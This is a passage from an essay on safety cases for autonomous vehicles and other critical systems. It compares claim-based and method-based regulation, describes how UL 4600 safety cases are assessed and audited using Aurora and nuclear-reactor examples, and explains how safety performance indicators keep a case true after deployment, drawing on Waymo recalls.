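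Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and still calls them "invaluable". According to Hawkins, he concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that the services write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. The Ministry of Defence kept safety cases for military aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on writing them, *MASSC*, presents the failings of the Nimrod safety case as pitfalls to avoid.

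#### Can a safety case resist the bias?

A common reply to Leveson is that confirmation bias exists under every kind of regulation. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer from it too. Another engineer in the thread, who had worked on a safety case for a rail authority, agreed with Leveson about the bias but called it a natural human failing prevalent in all regulatory frameworks.

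This reply is only half convincing, because a method rule can limit the harm a biased author does. A team that must test on 20,000 night images can't skip the test to avoid a bad result. Under a claim rule, the team chooses the evidence, so it may pick whatever makes the system look safest.

Hawkins's better reply is to make authors look for defeaters each time they add a level to the argument. They can then rebut each defeater, change the system or the argument, add grounds for confidence, add claims about how people will use the system, or arrange to monitor the problem in service. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, one defeater is that patients might modify the pump, and the makers rebut it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Another is that users might not follow the user's guide. Tests of the pump can't address that, so the safety case needs training records and audits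 from hospitals or homes where people use the pump.

Hawkins would record the challenges so that readers can see which ones the author considered. The method is sensible and costs less than new notations or software. But Hawkins illustrates it with a simple example and does not test whether it helps authors find more faults. The method also doesn't remove the need for outside reviewers. According to Wilkinson, a regulator's rigorous challenge is the main defence against the bias in the British and Australian offshore regimes.

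### Vagueness, expertise and cost

Companies will interpret the phrase "reliably enough" in our claim rule differently. One might stage 30,000 encounters with dummies and another 300, and both could write a fluent argument that their evidence suffices. Haddon-Cave recounts Kelly's warning about authors who claim to have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then simply refer the reader to the hazard log, where the truth is less straightforward. Method rules prevent this kind of evasion because a requirement such as having 100,000 images is either met or not.

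However, uniform methods don't guarantee uniform safety. The 100,000-image test is much stricter than necessary for a car on slow, well-lit streets and too lenient for one on fast, dark roads. A claim-based standard can also reduce the differences between companies by requiring narrower claims, common definitions and a written risk limit. Each addition restricts the developer's freedom, so a standard that eliminated these differences would be close to a method-based one.

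#### Who can judge the argument?

Almost any careful engineer could check whether a developer followed the method rule. Assessing compliance with the claim rule takes someone who knows how perception software fails, and people with that knowledge can usually earn more by building the software. Critics therefore worry that regulators lack the expertise that claim-based standards require.

It is plausible that non-prescriptive standards demand more competent regulators, but *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) treats this as an open question and outlines experiments to test it. The doubt is reasonable, because a regulator that prescribes methods also needs experts to choose good methods and to notice when they stop working. But it needs them mainly when it writes and revises the rule, and can then use less specialised staff to check each product.

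Wilkinson suggests that British and Australian offshore regulators have had higher status and salaries than their American counterparts. If so, a country that copied the British rules without giving its inspectors similar status and pay might get much worse results.

Software might eventually do some of the reviewing. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) wrote established review criteria as formal rules and used them to instruct four language models to review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Most models did fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Developers have since released much stronger models, so repeating the experiment would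 probably give better results.

The models could save a lot of work, since a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. But developers can use the same models to write their cases. Assessors may soon receive far more well-written arguments, and good writing will be a weaker sign that the author has thought carefully about the system.

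#### What it costs

The best figures come from the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Researchers at Aberdeen University estimated that the regulations had cost the offshore industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, including repairs and improvements to the installations as well as writing the cases. The total was near the bottom of the range the Executive had forecast. Its economists expected the regulations to cost £1.55 billion to £2.4 billion over 15 years and to bring benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion, mostly from fewer minor accidents. At the time of the evaluation, companies could value only a small part of those benefits in money.

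Many managers found the process too bureaucratic. One complained about writing separate cases for installations with identical designs, which does sound wasteful. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* raises a broader concern about a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

Rules that prescribe methods also have costs, but they are less visible. If a rule requires every developer to label 100,000 images when a cheaper simulation would reveal more faults, the waste won't appear in any budget for regulatory compliance.

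#### Comparing companies and helping beginners

To rank detectors, a regulator needs every company to use the same test. If the regulator prescribes only the claim, one company might report missed people, another missed images, and a third collisions in simulation. UL 4600 helps a little by requiring particular error rates, but a miss rate from sunny streets still can't be compared with one from rainy nights. Even with a common test, a ranking doesn't show whether the best detector is safe enough.

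A claim rule also gives a new team little help, because the team learns what it has to show at the end of the project but not how to start. Hawkins quotes a complaint from *The Nimrod Review* that the aims and philosophy of safety cases were clear, but that there was "limited practical guidance" on constructing one. Templates and worked examples can fill much of this gap, so the gap is a stronger argument for publishing guidance than for abandoning claims.

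Experienced teams may have the opposite problem and use their freedom to avoid good methods. In a mailing-list post, *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Koopman (2025) warns against rejecting proven techniques with the excuse that new systems need new ones. Koopman says ISO 26262 is plainly suitable for simple microcontroller software, for example, but some companies apparently don't want to apply it. Engineers tend to see value in the standard but are in a hurry, and executives don't want to be accountable for complying with it. A claim-based standard makes this evasion easier, unless the assessor insists on an equally good alternative.

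### What studies have measured

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support the claim. Even if the rates were higher, drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regulation, so comparing it with other industries would reveal little about safety cases.

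The Health and Safety Executive's evaluation is more informative because it looked at a single industry as the rules changed. It combined five studies:

- a survey of senior managers at 21 companies, with additional interviews at four contractors
- a survey of compliance costs at the same companies
- a questionnaire that 1,102 offshore workers returned
- a review of how the Executive had assessed the safety cases
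- an analysis of predicted risk at 13 installations

Managers generally thought the regulations had improved safety management, and one said that they "forced us to go back to first principles". Among the workers, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. The analysis of the 13 installations matters more, because workers can feel confident on a dangerous platform. In their safety cases, operators had estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Across the installations, these estimates added up to 4 expected deaths a year before the improvements and 1.19 after, a reduction of about 70%.

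These figures are predictions from the companies' own safety cases, not counts of deaths, and the researchers could only use cases that contained enough numbers. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the predicted reduction, so the other ten installations together contributed only about half a death a year. The Executive itself thought the regulations were unlikely to be the sole cause, since companies had also changed their practices because of Piper Alpha, other laws and business pressures. In the managers' survey, 9 of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while 10 of the others credited mainly Lord Cullen's report.

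The study also has no comparison group. Inspectors with a good list of required improvements might have found the same faults on the three old platforms. In a later study for the Health and Safety Executive, researchers tried to compare two regimes directly by estimating what would have happened if offshore installations had continued to need a Certificate of Fitness instead of moving to a newer system called verification. They couldn't find enough cost data or isolate the effect of the change, so they interviewed people in the industry.

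Research on safety cases in general has similar limits. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They consider a 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill the main work on the subject, but it relies on a literature review and practitioners' self-reports in interviews. Habli and colleagues work at York, where much of the method originated, which makes their scepticism more credible. They also point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence, and that weak evidence for a benefit is not evidence that there is none.

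Graydon and Holloway (2015) report on a workshop about practical ways for researchers to assess software safety standards. They describe the present situation as an unplanned experiment in which industries rely on standards without collecting the data that would show whether the standards work.

Habli and colleagues outline how a planned experiment might work. Teams working on aircraft software would each produce a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would assess each team's understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then compare safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues expect that the study would be expensive and that managers would not pay to develop the same system several times, so observing real projects is more realistic.

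The newer research doesn't fill this gap. In 2025, Hawkins proposed a way to write safety cases, and Yu and colleagues measured the quality of reviews, but neither tested whether safety cases lead to safer products. For now, the choice between prescribing claims and prescribing methods has to rest mostly on reasoning about how each would work in a particular industry, with some help from case histories.

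### Mixing claims and methods

Standards usually mix the two approaches. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, has a separate "blended" category for assurance that combines prescription with goals. Leveson counts the requirement to produce a safety case as itself prescriptive. Wilkinson replies that this is true only in a narrow, academic sense, because the company still decides what to argue in its case.

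Lord Cullen recommended both kinds of rule after Piper Alpha, and Britain supplemented its offshore safety cases with regulations on fires, explosions and emergencies. In the 1995 survey, managers' most common worry about the new regime was a return to prescription, and one manager feared that the supporting regulations would weaken the safety case.

UL 4600 is close to the claim-based end, but it still requires a few work products such as a hazard log. This would be hard to object to, since a developer can't argue convincingly that it has dealt with its hazards without listing them. Koopman thinks a team that finds an entry in UL 4600 onerous should work out why the entry is there and then explain how its own approach covers the same issue.

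York's guidance on autonomous systems, SACE, is closer to the middle. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), sets out 31 activities in eight stages and uses "shall" to mark required elements. For a robotaxi, engineers would start by defining what the car does on its own, the environment it drives in and the scenarios it will meet. They would then analyse its interactions and decisions to find hazardous scenarios, define a safe way of operating, derive safety requirements, and check the design and its possible failures. A separate stage covers what happens when the car leaves its intended environment, and the last stage covers verification.

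Every stage ends with an activity in which engineers fill in a template for part of the safety argument, so eight of the 31 activities consist of writing the argument. The other 23 mostly produce its content. The guidance also gives a new team a place to start. A team that follows it has to begin the argument before designing the car, which answers Leveson's complaint about safety cases that engineers write after the fact.

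SACE still leaves a great deal open. Its templates show the general form of an argument but do not require a particular structure, and SACE assumes that somebody else has defined "sufficiently safe". It covers development, but not the safety work that continues in service or the design of individual components. For components that use machine learning, engineers turn to a companion document, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). Our pedestrian detector would fall mostly under AMLAS, while SACE would help to determine what the car as a whole needs from it.

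A regulator could also combine the approaches in a single rule, keeping the claim about detecting pedestrians and requiring the developer to include the 100,000-image test among the evidence. Assessors could then compare companies on the test, and a developer whose cars drive at 60 miles per hour would still have to explain what the test leaves out. The danger is that everyone would focus on the score and treat the explanation as a formality. To prevent this, assessors would have to be willing to reject a car that had passed the test.

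### Where each approach works better

Prescribed methods work best when products are similar and their dangers are familiar. Leveson contrasted safety cases with the US Navy's prescriptive approach to nuclear submarines, and Wilkinson's reply shows why that approach suits the Navy. A single organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of boat, so it can learn what works and require it everywhere. Offshore installations range from floating drilling rigs to fixed production platforms, many companies run them, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design. A rule that makes one platform safer might be irrelevant or even harmful on another.

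The case for prescribing methods is weaker when a system is novel. Habli and colleagues use the McDermid Square, a diagram in the Ministry of Defence's 2007 safety standard, as an example of a testable theory. The theory is that a developer needs more extensive argument and evidence, and more independent scrutiny, as the problem and the solution become less familiar. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous and clearer argument would make little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, whose software follows fixed rules, but would reduce software-related safety events in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. This is plausible but still only a hypothesis. A committee writing a standard has probably thought of most of what can go wrong with the brakes, whereas the developer of the unmanned aircraft has to do much of that thinking.

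One vehicle can need both approaches. A robotaxi's brake controller is a familiar component, so its makers would need a very good reason to depart from established methods. The perception software is less familiar, so a fixed list of tests is more likely to miss something important. Within a single company, method rules may also work well for perception, because the cars are nearly identical and the same engineers can change a rule as soon as it stops making sense. The company can then use its safety case to explain to outsiders why its internal rules are good enough.

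Whether a regulator should prescribe claims or methods depends as much on its expertise as on how new the technology is. If it has few experts and the technology is familiar, prescribing methods is safer, because the regulator can check them reliably. If it has good experts and the technology is new, it should prescribe claims and let the experts challenge the arguments. The hardest situation is when the technology is new and the regulator has little expertise, because a required test may miss the dangers that matter and the regulator can't tell whether a persuasive safety case is right. Neither kind of rule solves this, so the regulator would do better to bring in outside experts, and to keep fleets small and their operating conditions narrow until it has them.

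## How a safety case is checked

UL 4600 requires every safety case to have a self-assessment by the developer's own team and an independent assessment by people separate from that team. The standard sets no limit on risk, so the assessors judge whether the argument shows that the vehicle meets the limit its developer chose, rather than producing a score.

### What an assessor looks for

Here is a branch of a robotaxi's safety case that is short enough to check in full. The numbers are invented.

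- Sub-claim: a car that stops because it is unsure what to do does not block the road for an unacceptable time.
  - Sub-claim: a remote agent answers at least 99% of the cars' requests for help within 30 seconds.
    - Evidence: a log of all 2,000 requests in March, of which agents answered 1,990 in time.
  - Sub-claim: once an agent has answered, the car clears the road within a minute.
    - Evidence: timed trials on 50 streets.

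An assessor would usually start with the form of the case. Each claim should be a statement that can be true or false, each branch should end in evidence or a marked assumption, and the documents the case refers to should exist. Our branch nearly passes, but the developer still has to define "an unacceptable time". The assessor would also check that the trials used the software version the company plans to deploy. Software could do much of this checking. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of such cases, and Wagner and Carlan draw on it for their assessment criteria.

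The assessor next checks coverage by going through the standard's required claims and topics and finding where the case deals with each. This can be hard because developers can arrange the case as they like. Three branches may together satisfy one requirement, or a claim may repeat the standard's wording but cover less than the standard asks for. An assessor who only searched for keywords would find "remote agent" in our branch and not check whether the branch covers everything the standard requires.

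The assessor also reads the recorded reason for every topic the developer left out. Suppose the developer of our robotaxi left out the loss of the mobile network because the city has excellent reception. The assessor should reject that reason because, although reception is excellent on a normal day, a power cut can shut down the masts as well as the traffic lights.

Then the assessor checks whether each conclusion in the argument follows from the claims below it. Even if both of the narrower claims in our branch are true, one request in a hundred may still wait for an hour. This might be tolerable if the late answers were spread over the year, but not if they all came on the same evening, when a blackout had stopped hundreds of cars. The conclusion doesn't follow, so the developer needs to add a claim about how many cars the agents can help at the same time.

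Finally, the assessor weighs the evidence. The agents answered 99.5% of requests in time, and 2,000 requests are enough that luck is unlikely to explain the result. But if no more than five cars asked for help at once in March, the log provides almost no evidence about a blackout. The assessor should also ask who picked the 50 streets, and whether "answered" means that a person looked at the camera feed or that a computer acknowledged the call. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl, in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), include generic ones for defeaters and for confidence in evidence, which reviewers can use to look for doubts like these.

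The most serious faults in our branch appeared only in the last two checks. An assessor who stopped after checking form and coverage would have asked for a definition and approved the rest of the branch.

### A larger role for the independent assessor

Under the first edition of UL 4600, the independent assessor was "primarily doing an audit" of the safety case's completeness and traceability, as Koopman explained in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Experts within the development team made the substantive technical assessment. In our example, the independent assessor would have confirmed that the March log existed and that the case referred to it correctly. Colleagues of whoever chose the log would have judged whether a quiet month was good enough.

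The second edition (March 2022) changed this. According to Koopman's page for *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), the development team still creates and vets its own safety case, but the independent assessor now examines both its form and its technical substance. The team's own check, which was always more than an audit, was renamed from "self-audit" to "self-assessment", according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

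The change is clearly an improvement, because people struggle to notice flaws in their own arguments. It also makes the independent assessor's job much harder, because judging whether a perception test is convincing takes the expertise to design one, not just the patience to check that links work. If a company can't find an assessor with that expertise, the assessment may remain an audit in practice. The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, even though it had an independent adviser.

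Self-assessment is not a good final check, but it is still useful because the team knows which results it was nervous about and can fix a weak branch of the argument months before an outsider sees it.

### Employees and secrets

UL 4600 lets a company use its own employee as the independent assessor, as long as the employee has an arm's-length relationship with the development team. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that he encourages companies to use an outside body such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register instead.

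An employee reviewing a safety case can read the source code without a legal agreement, knows whom to ask, and can follow the project for years, whereas an outside firm may have only a few months. But an employee who rejects the safety case may delay a launch that the employer's finances depend on. An outside firm has a similar but milder conflict of interest, because the developer pays it and can choose another firm next time.

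The developer can also keep the whole process secret. According to Koopman's answers, UL 4600 doesn't require a company to show technical information from the safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report describes how far the case conforms to the standard, but not what the case contains. Conforming doesn't earn a certificate, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only "the people in the room" know that the independent assessor has signed off.

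The published standard therefore loses most of the transparency and shared learning that external assessment was meant to provide under the 2019 proposal. If an assessor at one company discovers that a blackout would overwhelm the company's remote agents, other companies may have to discover the same problem themselves, and might not do so until a blackout happens.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a safety case secret. A full case would reveal a lot about the design to competitors, and its list of known weaknesses would interest anyone who wanted to attack the cars. But these reasons don't justify hiding from the public who assessed the case, what the assessor examined or whether the assessor had reservations.

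At British test sites, by contrast, the organisation that runs the site reviews the safety case of the company that wants to use it. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for these reviewers, highlights the evidence they should look for and adjusts the amount of work to the risk. A trial on a closed track with a safety driver mainly needs a risk assessment and a description of how staff will run it. A trial without a safety driver generally needs nearly everything in the guide, including a system safety case and a security case. Zenzic asks the sites to accept whatever format a company already uses, which saves the company time but makes it harder for reviewers to compare cases. The guide covers only research trials, where operational precautions such as a safety driver can make up for doubts about the technology in a way they can't for a commercial service without drivers.

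### Aurora's framework from an assessor's point of view

Aurora, the self-driving truck company that took over Uber's self-driving division, has described how it uses safety cases in more detail than most developers. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, explain that the company maintains one large framework of claims and derives a separate safety case from it for each use. Five principles form the top of the framework:

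- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works as intended.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe after a fault, such as a damaged sensor or a burst tyre.
- **Continuously improving:** the company finds and resolves anomalies that could affect safety.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Most claims about cybersecurity are here.
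- **Trustworthy:** the public can have confidence in the company as well as in its vehicles.

Aurora derives a safety case from the framework by "tailoring" claims in and out. A case for trucks with a safety driver on board includes claims about hiring, training and certifying drivers. When Aurora removes the driver, it drops those claims because they are no longer relevant, and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

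An assessor should look closely at tailoring, because any claim removed from the case may have covered more than its wording suggests. A trained driver, for example, would smell smoke or hear a loose load, even if no claim mentioned it. To check the driverless case, the assessor would need a list of everything the driver contributed and a claim that replaces each contribution. Comparing the driverless case with the one for a human driver is a quick way to start the list.

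Each claim at Aurora has a single owner, who is responsible for getting the evidence finished. Beuse and Lieu present this as project management, and admit that it is difficult when several departments work on the same claim. With a single owner, an assessor also knows whom to question.

The claims are worded loosely on purpose. One claim, that "prevailing industry best practices and standards are reviewed and adherence documented", doesn't name any standards, so Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting its argument. But the claim would also be true of a company that reviewed the wrong standards, so an assessor can't judge it without the supporting documents. Beuse and Lieu expect one set of evidence to show how the company surveys new standards and another, under a different principle, to trace those standards to engineering requirements.

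This makes it hard for outsiders to compare the framework with UL 4600. The two use different headings, so evidence for one clause of the standard may be spread over several of Aurora's principles, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a general claim satisfies a specific clause. Some of Aurora's claims have no counterpart in the standard. For example, UL 4600 doesn't cover road tests with a supervising driver, so Aurora had to write its own claims for them. Aurora also hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can look for missing topics but can't tell whether the claims on the topics it covers are well supported.

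Beuse and Lieu think every company in the industry should openly share its safety case, but they oppose making safety cases mandatory because companies might then treat them as a box-ticking exercise. The worry is reasonable, given what happened with the Nimrod, but it is also convenient for a company that would have to comply with the mandate. If sharing is voluntary, companies with poor safety cases are the least likely to do it.

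### An outside audit

In early 2026 Aurora hired Edge Case, the safety company that had helped UL develop UL 4600, to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the entire case but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It assessed the case against UL 4600, ISO 26262, the safety elements in NHTSA's guidance and other industry practices, and concluded that the case was well structured, in line with best practice and actively maintained.

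Sampling is hard to avoid when a case refers to thousands of documents, but it limits what an audit can find. If an assessor picks a share *f* of the claims at random, and *k* claims in the whole case lack proper support, the chance of missing all of the bad ones is roughly

P(miss all) ≈ (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a case has 1,000 claims and the assessor examines 100 of them at random. If 50 claims are badly supported, the chance of missing them all is below 1%. If only five are, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A random sample can therefore show whether a company is generally careless, but it can easily miss a few dangerous mistakes. Assessors are more likely to find those if they choose claims whose failure would kill people or claims that rest on new technology.

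A reviewer's finding that a safety case is well structured, well maintained and in line with best practice does not show that all its important claims are true. Edge Case also said it had confirmed that "hard facts" back Aurora's safety claims, but it can only have confirmed this for the claims it sampled.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on the board of Edge Case, which did the audit. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, Aurora says that he played no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. To their credit, both companies disclosed the tie, and the audit goes well beyond what UL 4600 requires of Aurora. But it would have been more persuasive if a firm without that tie had done it, or if the weaknesses the auditors found had been published.

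### Claims written by the assessor

An assessor who follows the developer's argument from top to bottom may come to see the vehicle as the developer does. *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the assessor avoid this by writing a small safety case about one of their own concerns and using it to test the one the applicant submitted.

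One worked example covers the APR1400, a Korean reactor design, and draws on documents from its application to the American nuclear regulator and the advice of an experienced assessor. The reactor's protection system has to "trip" the reactor, or shut it down in an emergency. The assessor claims that interactions between this system and its surroundings will not make the system worse at tripping the reactor.

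Gao and colleagues would not expect an applicant to put the assessor's claim at the top of a case, and it might not appear lower down either. An applicant might instead argue that the requirements lead to a safe system, that the finished system meets them, and that any behaviour beyond the requirements is justified. Interactions with the surroundings concern both the requirements and the finished system. If the people writing each of those two branches assumed that the other branch covered these interactions, the assessor would find the gap by checking the case against the claim.

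The claim was too broad for one study, so Gao and colleagues narrowed it to failures in the equipment that sends signals directly to the protection system. In simplified wording, the top of the assessor's case looks like this:

- Claim: no credible failure of the equipment that sends signals to the protection system leads to a missed trip because of how the protection system is designed.
  - Sub-claim: the design copes with such failures.
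    - Sub-claim: it copes with single random failures, such as a broken valve.
    - Sub-claim: it copes with systematic failures that affect several parts at once, such as an earthquake or a design error.
    - Sub-claim: it copes with any other failures.
  - Sub-claim: operation and maintenance keep the equipment able to do its job.

The regulator describes the random and systematic failures in its rules but also states that the rules are incomplete, which is why there is a sub-claim about other failures. Nobody can design a specific defence against a failure that nobody has thought of, so this sub-claim must be supported indirectly, for example by cautious design and several different layers of protection.

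For random failures, the assessor then asks whether the applicant identified them, described them correctly and dealt with them. The second question is easy to neglect. Engineers at Fukushima knew about the danger of a tsunami and had built a seawall, but they underestimated how high the water could rise, and the waves reached 13 to 14 metres. An assessor who checked only that tsunamis were on the list of hazards would have missed this error.

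Each answer needs evidence that the applicant's method suits the purpose and that qualified people applied it properly. Here the method was a failure mode and effects analysis, a table of the ways each part can fail, with the causes, the effects and whatever compensates for them. Engineers generally accept it for random failures. If an applicant used a newer method, the case would have to argue that the method itself is reliable. The robotaxi's March log could fail the first requirement even if the company had recorded every call perfectly, because counting calls in a quiet month is the wrong way to learn about a blackout.

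Gao and colleagues treat a claim of completeness, such as "all the hazards are identified", in a similar way. They want sub-claims that the method was likely to find all the hazards, that the team was qualified, and that someone searched properly for more hazards and found none. The last sub-claim is the most useful to an assessor because the assessor can repeat the search.

After these checks, the assessor may agree with the applicant, disagree, or ask for more explanation. Deciding what is good enough usually takes engineering judgement, so Gao and colleagues recommend that assessors and applicants agree in advance on how to handle common situations.

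They also explain why confirmation bias gets into the lowest levels of a case. Authors usually build an argument from the top down, although its logic runs from the evidence up, so they already know what the evidence is supposed to show when they reach it. An assessor can instead start with a test report and ask what it would support if there were no claim above it. Few people would conclude from the March log alone that the agents can cope with a citywide emergency.

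The published example contains only the assessor's claims, not the applicant's safety case or any faults the method found in it, so the method's value in practice is still unproven. The method also adds work to reviews that are already long. But the assessor's case can be small. For a robotaxi, it might be enough to start with the single claim that no failure outside the cars leaves many of them blocking the roads at once. To test that claim, the assessor would have to trace the traffic lights, the mobile network, the number of remote agents and the cars' own behaviour through several branches of the applicant's safety case, probably written by different teams.

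## Keeping the case true after deployment

An assessor checks a safety case at one moment, usually before launch, but the vehicle may then drive for years. Some of the case's claims can become false during that time, and the developer may not notice without continuing to compare them with what happens on the road.

### Why a sound case goes out of date

Software updates are the most obvious reason a safety case can stop being true after deployment. In 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the recall to software released from 20 August and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Waymo's field monitoring had detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on 22 September, then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm.

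An update can also weaken the evidence for claims that are still true. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) points out that miles driven before a software change may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is.

The roads change too, such as when a crew closes a freeway ramp for the night. And some dangers are so rare that only a large fleet will meet them. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer who has collected data from 100 million miles of driving. An event that happens once every 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of being absent from those data. If there are 1,000 kinds of such event, about 370 will be missing. Although each kind is very rare, the fleet will meet one of the missing kinds roughly every 270,000 miles.

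### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to look for false claims. An SPI is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold whose violation suggests that the claim is false. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, insist that an SPI have a measurement, a threshold and a claim. "The camera misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an SPI, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on the car's other sensors. A measure of cornering smoothness can have a threshold, but it measures comfort and probably doesn't bear on any safety claim.

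SPIs have a different purpose from the evidence in the case, even when both use the same kind of data. Wagner and Carlan explain that developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas an SPI detects situations where the claim might be false.

Some violations are visible only across a whole fleet. Suppose a claim allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and the first happens after 10 million. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one incident by then was about 10%, so this could be bad luck. The chance of two or more was about 0.5%, so a second incident soon afterwards would be strong evidence against the claim.

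The absence of safety performance indicator (SPI) violations is weaker evidence than a violation. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its SPI is still within the threshold. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for engineers to monitor all of them.

#### From a violation to a repair

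The feedback loop has six steps:

1. The developer chooses a claim, such as "the car does not enter closed freeway lanes", and gives it an SPI, such as the number of entries per million freeway miles.
2. The fleet's data show that the number has exceeded its threshold.
3. The operator limits the danger while engineers investigate. Depending on the risk, it can lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or ground the fleet.
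4. Engineers look for the cause.
5. They repair the car, the argument or both. They may also add an SPI that would have given an earlier warning.
6. The developer checks that the violations have stopped.

Waymo responded in much the same way to a problem with freeway construction zones in 2026. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo soon restricted freeway driving, but Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* reports that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways that month.

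The diagnosis was that the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 8 June Waymo's safety board approved a recall of 3,871 cars. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July after software updates (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). But the November recall reported by The Straits Times covered closed freeway lanes as well as officers directing traffic by hand, so the earlier updates may not have fully fixed the problem.

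Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, propose "meta-SPIs" to detect failures in the loop itself. One would detect violations that continued despite a restriction, in which case the operator should tighten the restriction. If Waymo's April restrictions also applied in the Bay Area, the events of 18 May would have triggered this indicator. Another would detect new violations arriving before engineers had finished analysing the previous ones. A third would detect losses that occurred without warning from the indicators lower in the case. The proposal is sensible, but they have yet to validate it in practice.

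A developer can sometimes restore the case by narrowing its scope until a software fix is ready. Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down, but not stop, for a flooded lane they couldn't cross. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. This made it easier to support the claim that the cars handle their operational design domain safely, because that domain then contained fewer floods.

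Repairing only the argument is more suspect, because raising a threshold is the easiest way to end a violation. The change can be justified if the threshold was too strict, for example because its author assumed that every missed pedestrian leads to a collision, but an independent assessor should review the reasons for it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count bad outcomes that have already happened, such as crashes and near misses. Leading indicators measure conditions that may cause such outcomes later, such as sensor faults. Wagner and Carlan attach lagging indicators to claims near the top of the safety case and leading ones to claims deeper in it. For a robotaxi, the arrangement might look like this:

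- Claim: the robotaxi harms no more people than its risk limit allows.
  - Lagging indicator: deaths and injuries per million miles.
  - Sub-claim: the car rarely hits pedestrians.
    - Lagging indicator: collisions and near misses with pedestrians.
    - Sub-claim: the car rarely fails to detect pedestrians.
      - Leading indicator: how often the camera misses a pedestrian whom another sensor detects.
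      - Sub-claim: the camera works properly.
        - Leading indicator: camera faults per thousand hours.

Data on the lower indicators accumulate much faster, and a violation of one usually does no harm because other parts of the car compensate. UL 4600 doesn't let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone.

The freeway problem shows why. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, NHTSA's data contained only four incidents on or near freeways around Phoenix, none of them involving a construction zone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, though it warned that the two are difficult to compare. Crash data alone would have shown an excellent record and no sign that cars were driving into construction zones.

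Leading indicators are useful only if they predict harm. Suppose the developer expects one near miss for every 1,000 pedestrians the camera misses, because other sensors usually detect them. If the fleet records 20,000 camera misses and 60 near misses, camera misses are leading to near misses three times as often as expected, and the developer should lower the threshold for camera misses. UL 4600 highly recommends this kind of comparison.

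### How many miles would be enough?

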